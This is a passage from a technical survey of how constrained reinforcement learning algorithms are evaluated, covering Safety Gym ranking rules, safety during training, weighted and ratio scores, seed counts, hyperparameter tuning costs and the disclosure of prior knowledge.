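The team then switched to a more traditional design. One neural network found the road in each image, and hand-written rules set the steering and speed. During the practice hour, the car drove cautiously around the new track while the team's software collected images to improve this network. The car then followed the centre of the track at no more than 36 km/h to gather examples for a second network, which learnt to recognise approaching difficult corners. In the test, the car averaged 92.5 km/h, compared with 70.9 km/h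 for an earlier version without the second network.

This is a good example of learning with little danger, but it does not show that the team chose this approach because infractions were counted. Mares and colleagues attribute their choice to the time limit. Their software made five or six decisions a second, so the practice hour contained about 20,000 steps, while Ray and colleagues trained their simplest robot for 10 million. Learning to drive by trial and error would have been very difficult in that time even if crashes had not mattered. Mares and colleagues also do not report how many infractions their car committed during practice.

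Francis and colleagues note that the other top teams also relied on planning or hand-written rules to control the car, and that teams racing real full-size cars generally do the same because crashes are expensive. This suggests another problem with comparing the regret of reinforcement learning algorithms only with each other. Where harm during training is real and serious, a careful developer may not use any of them. The algorithms then have to outperform a hand-written controller, which caused no accidents during training because it learnt very little. But this is also why reducing regret would be valuable, since it could make reinforcement learning an option where nobody would risk it now.

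### What benchmarks report

Benchmark papers since 2019 have followed Ray and colleagues' proposal only in part:

| Benchmark | Final reward and cost | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | Yes | Cost rate in the main tables |
| GUARD (2023) | Yes | Cost rate alongside reward and cost |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Yes | A chart and comments, but no figures in the results tables |
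| DSRL (2023) | Yes | Not applicable |
| CRAX (2026) | Yes | Cumulative violation in an appendix, for four methods on the easiest levels |

The gap in Safety-Gymnasium matters most, because Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for constrained learning with continuous control. Its results tables give each algorithm's final reward and cost from ten evaluations, but not its costs during training. Ji and colleagues chart those costs in bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian was in both extreme bands more often than CPO. PPO-PID earned similar rewards to PPO-Lagrangian but was strongly unsafe less often.

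CRAX has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Three methods exceeded the limit on Humanoid Velocity before ending within it, but the paper's main results don't show this. The appendix that shows it covers only a third of the combinations of task and difficulty.

Adding the cost rate to a results table takes almost no work, and readers who plan to train on real machines cannot calculate it from the final cost. Readers who train entirely in simulators can skip the column.

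Reporting the running total of cost at regular intervals would be more useful than reporting a single rate at the end. A run of 10 million steps needs only 100 numbers if the total is reported every 100,000 steps. A developer who plans to move to a real robot halfway through training could then subtract the halfway total from the final total to see how much unsafe behaviour occurred in the second half.

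## Turning several measures into a ranking

A developer who has to pick one algorithm needs more than a table with three numbers for each. If one algorithm earns more reward and another takes fewer unsafe steps, someone has to decide how much reward to give up to avoid one unsafe step. Every ranking rule weighs reward against unsafe steps in some way, and the weightings differ enough to change which algorithm ranks first.

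### The rules proposed with Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues use two rules to compare trained agents, while accepting that other rules may suit other situations:

1. Every agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that keeps to it.
2. If two agents keep to the limit and trained for the same number of steps, agent $A$ ranks above agent $B$ when it dominates $B$:

$$J_r(A) \ge J_r(B) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_c(A) \le \rho_c(B), \quad\text{with at least one of the two strict.}$$

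Here are four invented agents with a limit of 25:

| Agent | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 0.03 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0.04 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 0.02 |
| D | 40 | 26 | 0.01 |

D comes last because its final cost is 1 over the limit, although it has the highest return and the lowest cost rate. A dominates B. The rules do not rank A against C, because A has a higher return and C was safer during training.

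To compare algorithms over many environments, Ray and colleagues divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO, as they do with return. The formulas for violation and cost rate are

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}},$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. A normalised violation of 0 means that the final policy met the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. They average these scores over environments and seeds and apply the same two rules to the averages, with one relaxation: the average violation has to be zero or "within noise of zero".

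Researchers still check feasibility first. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks by checking which ones meet the cost limit, then comparing reward among those that do.

### How the five algorithms ranked

These are the averages over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three seeds each:

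| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If 0.018 and 0.026 count as noise, the two Lagrangian methods are feasible and the other three algorithms are not. CPO therefore ranks below PPO-Lagrangian, although its average return is more than three times as high. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has both the higher return and the higher cost rate.

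The comparison depends on the choice of environments. On the six Point robot environments, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher return (0.565 against 0.348) and a lower cost rate (0.274 against 0.278). On the Car and Doggo environments, neither algorithm dominates. Ray and colleagues also recommend a set of six environments for researchers with little computing power. TRPO-Lagrangian dominates there too, but only because its cost rate is slightly lower (0.322 against 0.323). A researcher who ran only those six would report TRPO-Lagrangian as the winner, which the results on the full set do not support.

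CPO's low rank was a surprise, given its theoretical guarantee. Achiam and colleagues derived this bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $J_c$ is here a discounted sum. The term $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action in place of the old one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the fraction comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon_c$ reaches about 0.07. The Safety Gym results are therefore compatible with the theorem, though not with CPO's good results in 2017. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors on harder tasks.

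The size of CPO's failure also varied a lot by robot. On the Doggo environments its average violation was 1.065, so it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores cost. On the Point environments it matched PPO's return (1.005) with about a third of PPO's violation and half of its cost rate. The rules don't rank infeasible agents against each other, so CPO and PPO both fail there, even though most people would call CPO's result an improvement.

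### The cliff at the limit

Checking feasibility first means that no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the limit, however slightly. This is sensible if the limit is a legal maximum or the load at which a cable snaps. It is harder to defend if someone chose a limit of 25 because it is a round number. The rule also ranks a robot that achieves nothing, like Doggo trained with PPO-Lagrangian, above one that completes the task at a cost of 25.1.

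Measurement noise makes the sharp pass/fail cutoff worse. If the cost limit is 25, a policy with a true cost of 24.5 will fail the check about 40% of the time when its measured cost has a standard error of 2. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a true cost below 21.7. The rule therefore favours algorithms that leave part of the budget unused, even though doing so has no value in the problem they were given.

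Ray and colleagues reasonably allow for noise. Their formula needs this allowance because normalised violation cannot be negative, so a run that measures slightly under the limit scores 0 and cannot offset one that measures slightly over. If measured costs scatter around the limit of 25 with a standard deviation of 2, the average excess is about $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. Where PPO has a cost of 60, that gives a normalised violation of $0.8/35 = 0.023$, which is about what the two Lagrangian methods scored. But the paper does not specify how large a violation can be and still count as noise. CPO would clearly fail at 0.593, but the rules don't determine whether a future algorithm that scored 0.08 with twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian would pass. Fixing the tolerance before the experiment would avoid this problem.

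### What an average over environments can hide

PPO-Lagrangian's average violation of 0.026 covers 54 training runs. The same average could come from small violations spread over many runs, or from a single run that exceeded the limit by 1.4 times as much as PPO while the other 53 stayed within it. The difference would matter to a developer whose application resembles the environment in that one run.

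Dividing by PPO's excess also makes the weight of a violation depend on the task. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues report the same final cost of 29.0, which is 4 over the limit, for CRPO on Humanoid Velocity and P3O on Point Circle. (CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise.) PPO, which ignores safety, exceeded the limit by 1,128 on Humanoid Velocity and by 20 on Point Circle, so the normalised violations would be 0.004 and 0.2. The same excess counts more than fifty times as much on Point Circle only because PPO's excess was smaller there.

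The formula fails when PPO already meets the limit, as it does on three of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty. The denominator is then $10^{-6}$, and a policy with a cost of 26 gets a normalised violation of one million. One such result would dominate any average. Dividing the excess by the limit $d$ instead, as Tomilin and colleagues do for violations during training, works on these tasks as long as $d$ is not zero.

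### When dominance gives no answer

Dominance is the least controversial part of the rules because it doesn't require deciding how much reward to give up for more safety. Anyone who wants more reward and less harm should prefer the dominant agent. But dominance leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If two agents were equally likely to come out ahead on each measure, independently of the other measures, one would dominate the other half of the time on two measures and a quarter of the time on three. Dominance should be less common in constrained learning, because taking more risk usually brings more reward.

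Ramanujam and colleagues compared eight algorithms on industrial planning problems by final reward and cost to find which were undominated. On two of the problems, five of the eight were undominated.

Dominance also doesn't account for the size of a difference. Over all 18 Safety Gym environments, TRPO-Lagrangian has 38% more normalised return than PPO-Lagrangian and an 8% higher cost rate. Many developers would accept that exchange, but under dominance it counts the same as any other trade-off. Dominance also can't rule out the method with the lowest cost rate unless another method ties with it, even if the robot only learns to stand still in a safe place.

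### Wins and safe tasks

CRAX's summary table avoids unranked pairs by counting the tasks each method wins. A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among the methods with a final cost below 25. A second column gives the share of tasks on which the method was safe. P3O won 8 of the 24 tasks and was safe on 71%, while PPO-Lagrangian won only 2 but was safe on 96%. The table does not weight wins against safety, so readers have to choose between the two columns themselves.

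A count of wins gives no credit for second place and treats all wins as equal. P3O's 8 wins include the hardest level of Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. It won that level with a reward of 0.1 because every other safe method scored 0.0. Unconstrained PPO scored 15.6, so none of the safe methods had learnt to do the task. PPO has 2 wins, as many as PPO-Lagrangian, from tasks where it happened to stay under the limit.

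The number of tasks a method wins also depends on which other methods it is compared with. Without P3O, PPO-Lagrangian would have won 5 tasks instead of 2 with the same policies.

The cliff at 25 affects both columns. Tomilin and colleagues publish every final reward and cost, so it is possible to recount with a pass mark of 26, leaving the training as it was:

| Method | Wins (below 25) | Safe (below 25) | Wins (below 26) | Safe (below 26) |
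|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |

CRPO now ties with FOCOPS on wins and with P3O on safety. Its policies tended to finish just above the limit, and five of its ten failures exceeded the limit by less than 1. P3O still leads, so that part of the result is more robust.

Neither column covers training. Under Ray and colleagues' second rule, P3O's large violations while it learnt could have cost it some of its victories.

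### A weighted score

Ramanujam and colleagues do put a price on safety, but they try every price. For each problem they first discard the dominated algorithms. They then rescale reward and cost to run from 0 to 1, and calculate

$$S_\alpha = \alpha\,\tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C},$$

where $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are the rescaled reward and cost, and $\alpha$ is the weight on reward. They do this for 101 weights from 0 to 1. The algorithm with the highest score at the most weights is the best performer.

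Treating all weights equally is a judgement, even though it looks neutral. At $\alpha = 1$ safety has no effect, and that weight influences the result as much as $\alpha = 0$ does. The formula also omits the cost limit, so reducing cost from 20 to 10 helps as much as reducing it from 35 to 25.

Applying the formula to the Safety Gym averages, with each scale running from the worst to the best of the five algorithms, gives a different result from the 2019 rules. TRPO-Lagrangian scores highest at 50 of the 101 weights, unconstrained TRPO, which ignores safety, at 43, and CPO at 8.

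The rescaling matters even more. Suppose there are only two algorithms, and one has both more reward and more cost. After rescaling, its reward and cost are both 1 and the other's are both 0, so its score is $2\alpha - 1$ and the other's is 0. It ranks higher whenever $\alpha$ is above one half, whether its cost is higher by 1 or by 10,000. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour methods with high reward.

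Ramanujam and colleagues' three-compressor plant, where SAC-Lagrangian saved money by leaving demand unmet, is probably a case of this. SAC-Lagrangian still shared first place on the version without random machine failures. TRPO-Lagrangian came first on the version with random failures, although Ramanujam and colleagues say that most algorithms performed much the same on both. Across all their problems, CPO met the cost limit four times but was never the best performer, while SAC-Lagrangian met it twice and was the best performer twice.

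A company that knows what its accidents cost can compute a weighted score by putting reward and cost in the same currency and using one weight, with no rescaling. But safety requirements seldom have a known price, as Ray and colleagues argue in discussing penalties during training.

### Reward divided by cost

A ratio also produces a single number, with no weight to choose. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use dominance first and turn to the ratio of reward to cost when it gives no answer. Their method, TU-Recovery, trains a recovery policy in advance, which takes over when the agent proposes a risky action. Two variants, SL and GC, also reward the agent for choosing actions like those of the recovery policy. Wang and colleagues then tested the trained agents without the recovery policy on a robot navigation task based on Safety Gym:

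| Method | Reward | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 22.1 | 15.8 | 1.40 |
| TU-Recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.96 |
| TU-Recovery with SL | 22.2 | 4.3 | 5.14 |
| TU-Recovery with GC | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.90 |

All three versions of TU-Recovery dominate the unconstrained agent, but none dominates another. SL ranks first by the ratio. With a limit of 25, however, all four agents would be feasible, and a designer who saw no value in being safer than the limit requires would pick plain TU-Recovery for its higher reward.

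In a ratio of reward to cost, halving the cost is equivalent to doubling the reward, at any level of either. An agent with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1 has a ratio of 10 and ranks above everything in the table, even though it does almost nothing. When the reward is negative, a higher cost improves the ratio. For example, an agent with a reward of −10 has a ratio of −2 at a cost of 5, but −1 at a cost of 10. The ratio is undefined when the cost is zero.

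The ranking also depends on which reward and cost figures are divided. Wang and colleagues report two ratios for the training period, one of maximum cumulative reward to maximum cumulative cost and one of their averages. SL is the worst of the three TU-Recovery versions by the ratio of maxima (1.05, compared with 1.23 for the plain version and 1.42 for GC), but the best by the ratio of averages (2.675, just ahead of GC at 2.669).

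The Safety Gym ranking is just as sensitive to the choice of formula. Dividing normalised return by normalised cost rate gives 1.25 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 1.21 for CPO, 1.09 for TRPO, 1.00 for PPO and 0.98 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian, which is in the top group under the 2019 rules, comes last, behind the two algorithms that ignore cost. Dividing by normalised violation instead puts it second, with 9.2 compared with CPO's 1.3.

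Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, avoid some of these problems by counting events over the whole of training. Each episode in their tasks can end in success or in a violation, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}.$$

The ratio (successes + 1) / (violations + 1) cannot be negative or undefined, and it includes the harm done during learning. But adding one to each count makes the first violation lower the score far more than any later one. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one, while going from 99 violations to 100 lowers its score by only 1%. If every violation breaks a robot, the hundredth is as bad as the first. The ratio also gives an agent that does nothing a score of 1, which is higher than the 0.51 for an agent with 50 successes and 99 violations.

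These properties affect how to read the headline result that Recovery RL trades off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation. With equal numbers of successes, a twentyfold advantage could mean 0 violations compared with 19, or 9 compared with 199. Thananjeyan and colleagues also report the successes and violations separately. On a task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling them, the better version of their method had the most successes and the fewest violations, so it ranks first by dominance, without a ratio.

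### Counting goals reached safely

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) argues for a single score because it is often unclear how much extra cost a gain in reward can justify. Its safe goal count is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without exceeding the cost budget. Its safe goal rate is how quickly that count rises, reported as the average share of recent episodes that add to it.

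Girstl and colleagues measured safe goal rates on a simulated floor plan with one, two or three rooms, where some areas cost 1 per step and the budget was 5 per episode. In one room, the two methods with PID-controlled penalties exceeded 80%, compared with about 70% for the group's own method, SafeDSR. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms, and only SafeDSR exceeded 30% with three. The safe goal rate is easy to understand, and an agent cannot score well by standing still or ignoring the costs. Girstl and colleagues also count it as an advantage that one extreme episode cannot distort the rate.

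A success rate that counts only episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the cost budget has a serious weakness as a safety measure, because it treats all other episodes alike. An episode that ends over budget scores zero whether its cost is 6 or 600, and so does one in which the agent waits harmlessly until time runs out. Suppose one agent reaches the goal safely in 60% of episodes and crashes in the other 40%, while another reaches it safely in 55% and stands still in the rest. The first agent has the higher rate despite its crashes. Treating a crash as no worse than standing still may be right for a vacuum cleaner that bumps into chair legs, but it is plainly wrong for a car.

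The count also favours faster agents, because Girstl and colleagues train every method for 500,000 steps rather than a fixed number of episodes. An agent that always reaches the goal safely in 50 steps collects 10,000 safe goals, while one that takes 100 steps to stay well clear of the costly areas collects 5,000. The safe goal rate does not have this bias, since both agents would score 100%.

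## Repetitions, tuning and prior knowledge that the scores leave out

Any ranking of algorithms is based on scores from a handful of training runs. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm with three seeds per environment. A seed determines the random numbers in a run, which affect things like the network's starting values and the agent's exploratory actions, so the same algorithm can produce very different policies with different seeds. Published scores also usually leave out the runs researchers used to choose their settings, and anything a method learnt before the scored training began.

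### How many seeds a comparison needs

Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task. They found that half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, a method with a measured reward of 100 could plausibly have a true average anywhere from 60 to 140, which is too wide a range to distinguish two methods whose rewards differ by a fifth.

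The standard formula for such an interval shows why very small samples do so badly. If $n$ runs have a mean of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the multiplier $t_n$ is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Half the width is therefore 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The multiplier is large for small samples because two or three runs give a poor estimate of $s$ as well as of the mean.

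A poor estimate of $s$ can also make the interval too narrow. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher who stopped at three seeds could not have detected this from the interval. If an algorithm fails in 10% of its runs, three seeds have a 73% chance of including no failure, and ten seeds have a 35% chance.

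The number of seeds needed depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results. With that many, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. P3O won the easiest level of Walker Pathway by only 0.5%, so another ten seeds could easily reverse that result.

### When the average hides an unsafe run

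If three seeds produce policies with costs of 5, 10 and 55, and the limit is 25, the method passes with an average of 23.3 even though one policy has a cost of more than twice the limit. More seeds do not remove the problem. Nine policies with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 150 have an average of 24, which also passes. A developer who trains a single policy with this method has perhaps a one in ten chance of getting one with a cost of six times the limit.

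This seems to have happened on Circle2D-2, where Eckel and colleagues set a cost limit of 5. WCSAC's final cost averaged 3.49 over three seeds, within the limit. But that average mixes runs that crossed the danger zone with runs that had no cost. Crossing the zone, as TRPO-Lagrangian did, incurs a cost of about 9. WCSAC's three runs had a combined cost of about 10.5, so one probably crossed and two stayed out. SAC-Lagrangian's average of 6.32 suggests two crossings. Whether each method meets the limit therefore depends on a single run.

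The unsafe run also improved WCSAC's apparent performance. WCSAC had the highest average return, −11.56, of the methods within the limit, and its two safe runs kept its average cost there. SAC-LB came second with −14.15, and all three of its runs were safe, since its average cost was zero. If WCSAC's unsafe run earned the same return as TRPO-Lagrangian, −4.23, its two safe runs averaged about −15.2, which is worse than SAC-LB.

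### The interquartile mean

Some researchers replace the mean with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it for game scores, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), because a few extreme scores can make the mean overstate an agent's typical performance.

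With three seeds, a quarter of the results is three quarters of a run. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the resulting formula for three results in ascending order:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{0.25\,x_1 + x_2 + 0.25\,x_3}{1.5}.$$

If three seeds give costs of 5, 10 and 75, the ordinary mean is 30 but the interquartile mean is 20. With a limit of 25, the method passes only if the interquartile mean is used. With ten seeds, the interquartile mean leaves out the two most dangerous policies entirely, however high their costs.

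Yun and colleagues report both the interquartile mean of the seeds' safety rates and the share of all episodes that were safe. The interquartile mean can overstate safety. On the drone task, it is 83.3% for CPO, but only 70.0% of CPO's episodes were safe. For SAC with a high penalty, it is 100%, although about one episode in a thousand broke the constraint. It can also understate safety, as on the vehicle task, where it is 16.7% for SAC-Lagrangian but 30.0% of the episodes were safe.

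Discarding extreme results is easier to defend for reward than for cost or safety regret. If a run fails to learn the task, the developer loses some computing time and can train again, so the typical result is a reasonable guide to what the method will eventually deliver. But discarding a run does not undo the harm the agent did during training, and a developer can discard an unsafe final policy only if testing reveals the danger. The ordinary mean is therefore the better average for cost and safety regret, and it should be reported with the worst seed's result and the number of seeds within the limit.

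### One setting that reversed a ranking

Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of each learning step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning them as part of the method. If researchers tune one algorithm extensively and run another with its default settings, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the algorithms.

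Tomilin and colleagues took most of their settings from software tuned for robots that walk without constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds for each value. One of these settings was PPO's clip, which limits how far an update can usefully change the probability of an action. At 0.3, PPO gives no credit for changing the probability by more than 30%. These are the results on the easiest level of Point Push:

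| Method | Reward, clip 0.3 | Cost, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS, which has no clip | 50.3 | 24.2 | – | – |

FOCOPS leads comfortably at the default setting but comes last when the other three methods use a clip of 0.1, even though the clip has nothing to do with how a method handles constraints. None of the values tested for FOCOPS would have restored its lead, because its highest reward on the task was 71.2. CRAX's main results use a clip of 0.3, and three of FOCOPS's six wins there came on Point Push. The search did not cover the two harder levels, so it is unclear how many of those wins would remain after tuning.

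Using the same settings for every method can make a comparison unfair, because a value that suits one method can hurt another. Yun and colleagues matched their baselines' settings to those of their own method where both had the same setting. Wagner and colleagues lowered their baselines' cost limit to zero and otherwise kept the defaults of a software library. For the one new setting in their own algorithm, they tried several values between 0.6 and 0.9. This gave their method a mild advantage, since the new setting had no default and they used 0.75 on every task. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes more tuning of its baselines, with three learning rates tried for every algorithm and then different cost budgets. It lists every configuration and the one chosen.

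In the CRAX experiments, tuning mostly affected reward, and the final costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS usually stayed close to the limit. Tuning also changed the cost of PPO-Sauté, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains and has a setting that discounts that budget over time. On Point Goal, a value of 0.95 for this setting gave a reward of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8, while 0.999 gave a reward of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2. A search based only on reward would have picked 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against choosing a model by reward alone and asks researchers to state whether safety constraints influenced the choice.

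### The harm done by discarded runs

Safety regret normally covers only the runs in the results table. Agents also drive through hazards in runs discarded during tuning, and a hyperparameter search can involve many such runs.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations, each for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25. The chosen configuration has an average cost of 20 per training episode, and the other 19 have an average of 60:

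| | Total cost | Environment steps | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen run | 200,000 | 10 million | 0.020 |
| 19 discarded runs | 11,400,000 | 190 million | 0.060 |
| Whole search | 11,600,000 | 200 million | 0.058 |

The published run accounts for less than 2% of the unsafe steps. A rival method that works without tuning, at a cost of 30 per episode, would have a total cost of 300,000. Its cost rate of 0.03 would look worse in the results table, even though the search for the tuned method caused 39 times as much harm. Cost rate is also a poor way to report the search, because the discarded runs add steps as well as cost. Including them multiplies the total cost by 58 but only roughly triples the rate.

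Stopping bad runs early reduces the total cost by less than it reduces the number of environment steps, because the most dangerous part of training comes first. Suppose the 19 discarded runs have an average cost of 150 in their first 1,000 episodes and 50 after that, which gives the same overall average of 60. Stopping them all after 1,000 episodes cuts environment steps by about 85%, but total cost by only 74%.

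Real searches can be much larger than 20 runs. *Saute RL* (2022) lists three values for each of four TRPO-Lagrangian hyperparameters, or 81 combinations if the search tried them all. The search must also have gone beyond the listed values, because the chosen penalty learning rate, 0.03, is not one of them. The CRAX tables cover 65 configurations, each trained with three seeds on three tasks, for a total of 585 runs. They list the final reward and cost of each configuration but not the violations during training, so readers cannot tell whether the clip of 0.1 made learning on Point Push safer or more dangerous.

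All this happened in simulators and harmed nobody. The number of constraint violations during tuning matters on a real machine, and engineers who tune ordinary controllers sometimes record it. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compares ways of tuning the controller of a motor-driven axis and reports how many violations each one causes. SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests settings near the edge of the safe range to find out how far the range extends, caused more violations than constrained Bayesian optimisation, which had a median of one. The researchers used constrained Bayesian optimisation on the real machine, with additional safety measures.

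### Tuning with fewer new runs

The obvious way to avoid this harm is to tune in a simulator and train once on the real machine, provided that settings that work well in the simulator also work well on the machine. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which concerns learning from stored records, uses a similar idea. It tries different settings on one randomly generated CMDP and rejects any that violate the constraint. From the rest, it picks the one that improves most on the policy that collected the data, and then uses it on 100 other random CMDPs. One search therefore serves 100 problems, but these all come from the same generator and may have much more in common than a warehouse and a hospital corridor do.

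Another approach is to adjust the settings during the run. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) describes an algorithm that updates its own safety-related hyperparameters as it learns. Any harm from a bad value then appears in the published training curve instead of in a discarded run. A person must still choose some settings, so this reduces the search without eliminating it.

A developer with stored records could also use them to estimate how well each candidate policy would do, and run only the most promising one. The search itself adds no harm. But the estimates are least reliable for policies that behave differently from the one that collected the records, and those may be the policies that most need checking.

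### What a method knew before training

A method can also have low safety regret because the dangerous learning took place before the count started. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a first policy as safe without some prior knowledge, which is why the theorems about violation-free learning assume a safe starting policy. But it is hard to compare a method that has such knowledge with one that does not.

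Narava and colleagues trained CAPSULE, their method for speed-limited robots, in two stages. It first used a million stored steps of experience to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then learnt the task over a million new steps, using the model to correct actions that might break the speed limit. They counted violations during this second stage, when CAPSULE had already received half of its experience. They compared it with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, but describe no stored data for these three methods.

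The stored transitions may well have included unsafe behaviour, because a model needs examples from near and beyond the speed limit to predict accurately there. If 10% of them were over the limit, collecting them involved 100,000 unsafe steps. If the transitions already existed for another purpose, using them added no harm, but the other methods could have used them too. CAPSULE also relies on a formula that marks which states are safe, whereas the Lagrangian methods learn only from the costs they incur. Its low violation count is good evidence that a model and a safety formula help, but much weaker evidence that CAPSULE would explore more safely than the others from the same starting point.

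Vignola and colleagues tested their algorithm on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, with the cost defined as the energy lost in collisions. They first trained on records of real driving, then let the car continue learning on the track, where it improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. Their comparison is more informative than CAPSULE's because the baseline seems to have differed from their algorithm in only one way. It enforced the limit on the average prediction of several networks, instead of on each network's prediction. The baseline had higher costs during training, which probably reflects the algorithm and not a worse start. A full account of the harm would include any collisions during the original recording.

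Yun and colleagues gave their method more than either: exact equations of motion, a controller they had proved safe within a small region, and a backup policy that steers the system back to that region. They trained the backup policy for 3 million simulated steps on the vehicle task and 5 million on the drone task, in episodes that ended when the system either reached the region or left the safe set. The software made the starting positions harder once 90% of recent vehicle episodes or 80% of recent drone episodes succeeded, so failure was a normal part of this stage.

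The main policy learnt its task only after the first stage, in 1 million steps for the vehicle and 1.5 million for the drone, with the safety layer correcting every action. If the guarantee holds, the cost rate of this second stage is zero. But the first stage was at least three times as long, and nothing in it prevented failures. The drone's main policy also started from one that had learnt to follow the loop without any safety mechanism. The cost rate of the second stage alone would therefore be a very misleading figure for the whole procedure. Yun and colleagues' published safety figures are for the final policies, so they do not claim low regret.

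### What a fair report would disclose

There are two reasonable ways to compare methods with different prior knowledge. One is to give every method the same data, model or starting policy, which tests the algorithms. The other is to let each method use whatever it needs and add the cost of obtaining it, which tests the complete procedures. For the second, the total is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{prior}} + C_{\text{tuning}} + C_{\text{final}},$$

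where $C_{\text{prior}}$ is the cost incurred in collecting data and training earlier policies, $C_{\text{tuning}}$ is the cost of the discarded runs, and $C_{\text{final}}$ is the cost of the published run. Simulated and real costs need separate totals, because adding them would treat a simulated collision as a real one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a new method is expected to beat unconstrained PPO on safety, and recommends also comparing it with constrained algorithms, a safety filter, a rule-based controller and a cautious offline method. The last three baselines matter most when the new method starts with a model or stored data, because they can use the same knowledge.

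A researcher could disclose the rest in a short appendix:

- the return, final cost and cost rate of every seed, and how many seeds met the limit
- the number of configurations tried for each method, the length of those runs, and the rule for choosing between them, including whether it took cost into account
- the total cost of all runs, including discarded ones, with simulated and real runs listed separately
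- the data, models, safety formulas and starting policies that each method had, and the unsafe steps involved in producing them

Most of this takes little work if the training software already records costs. The last item is harder because old data sets may not record who or what got hurt during collection. In that case, "unknown" is the right entry, because leaving the item out would let readers assume the number was zero.
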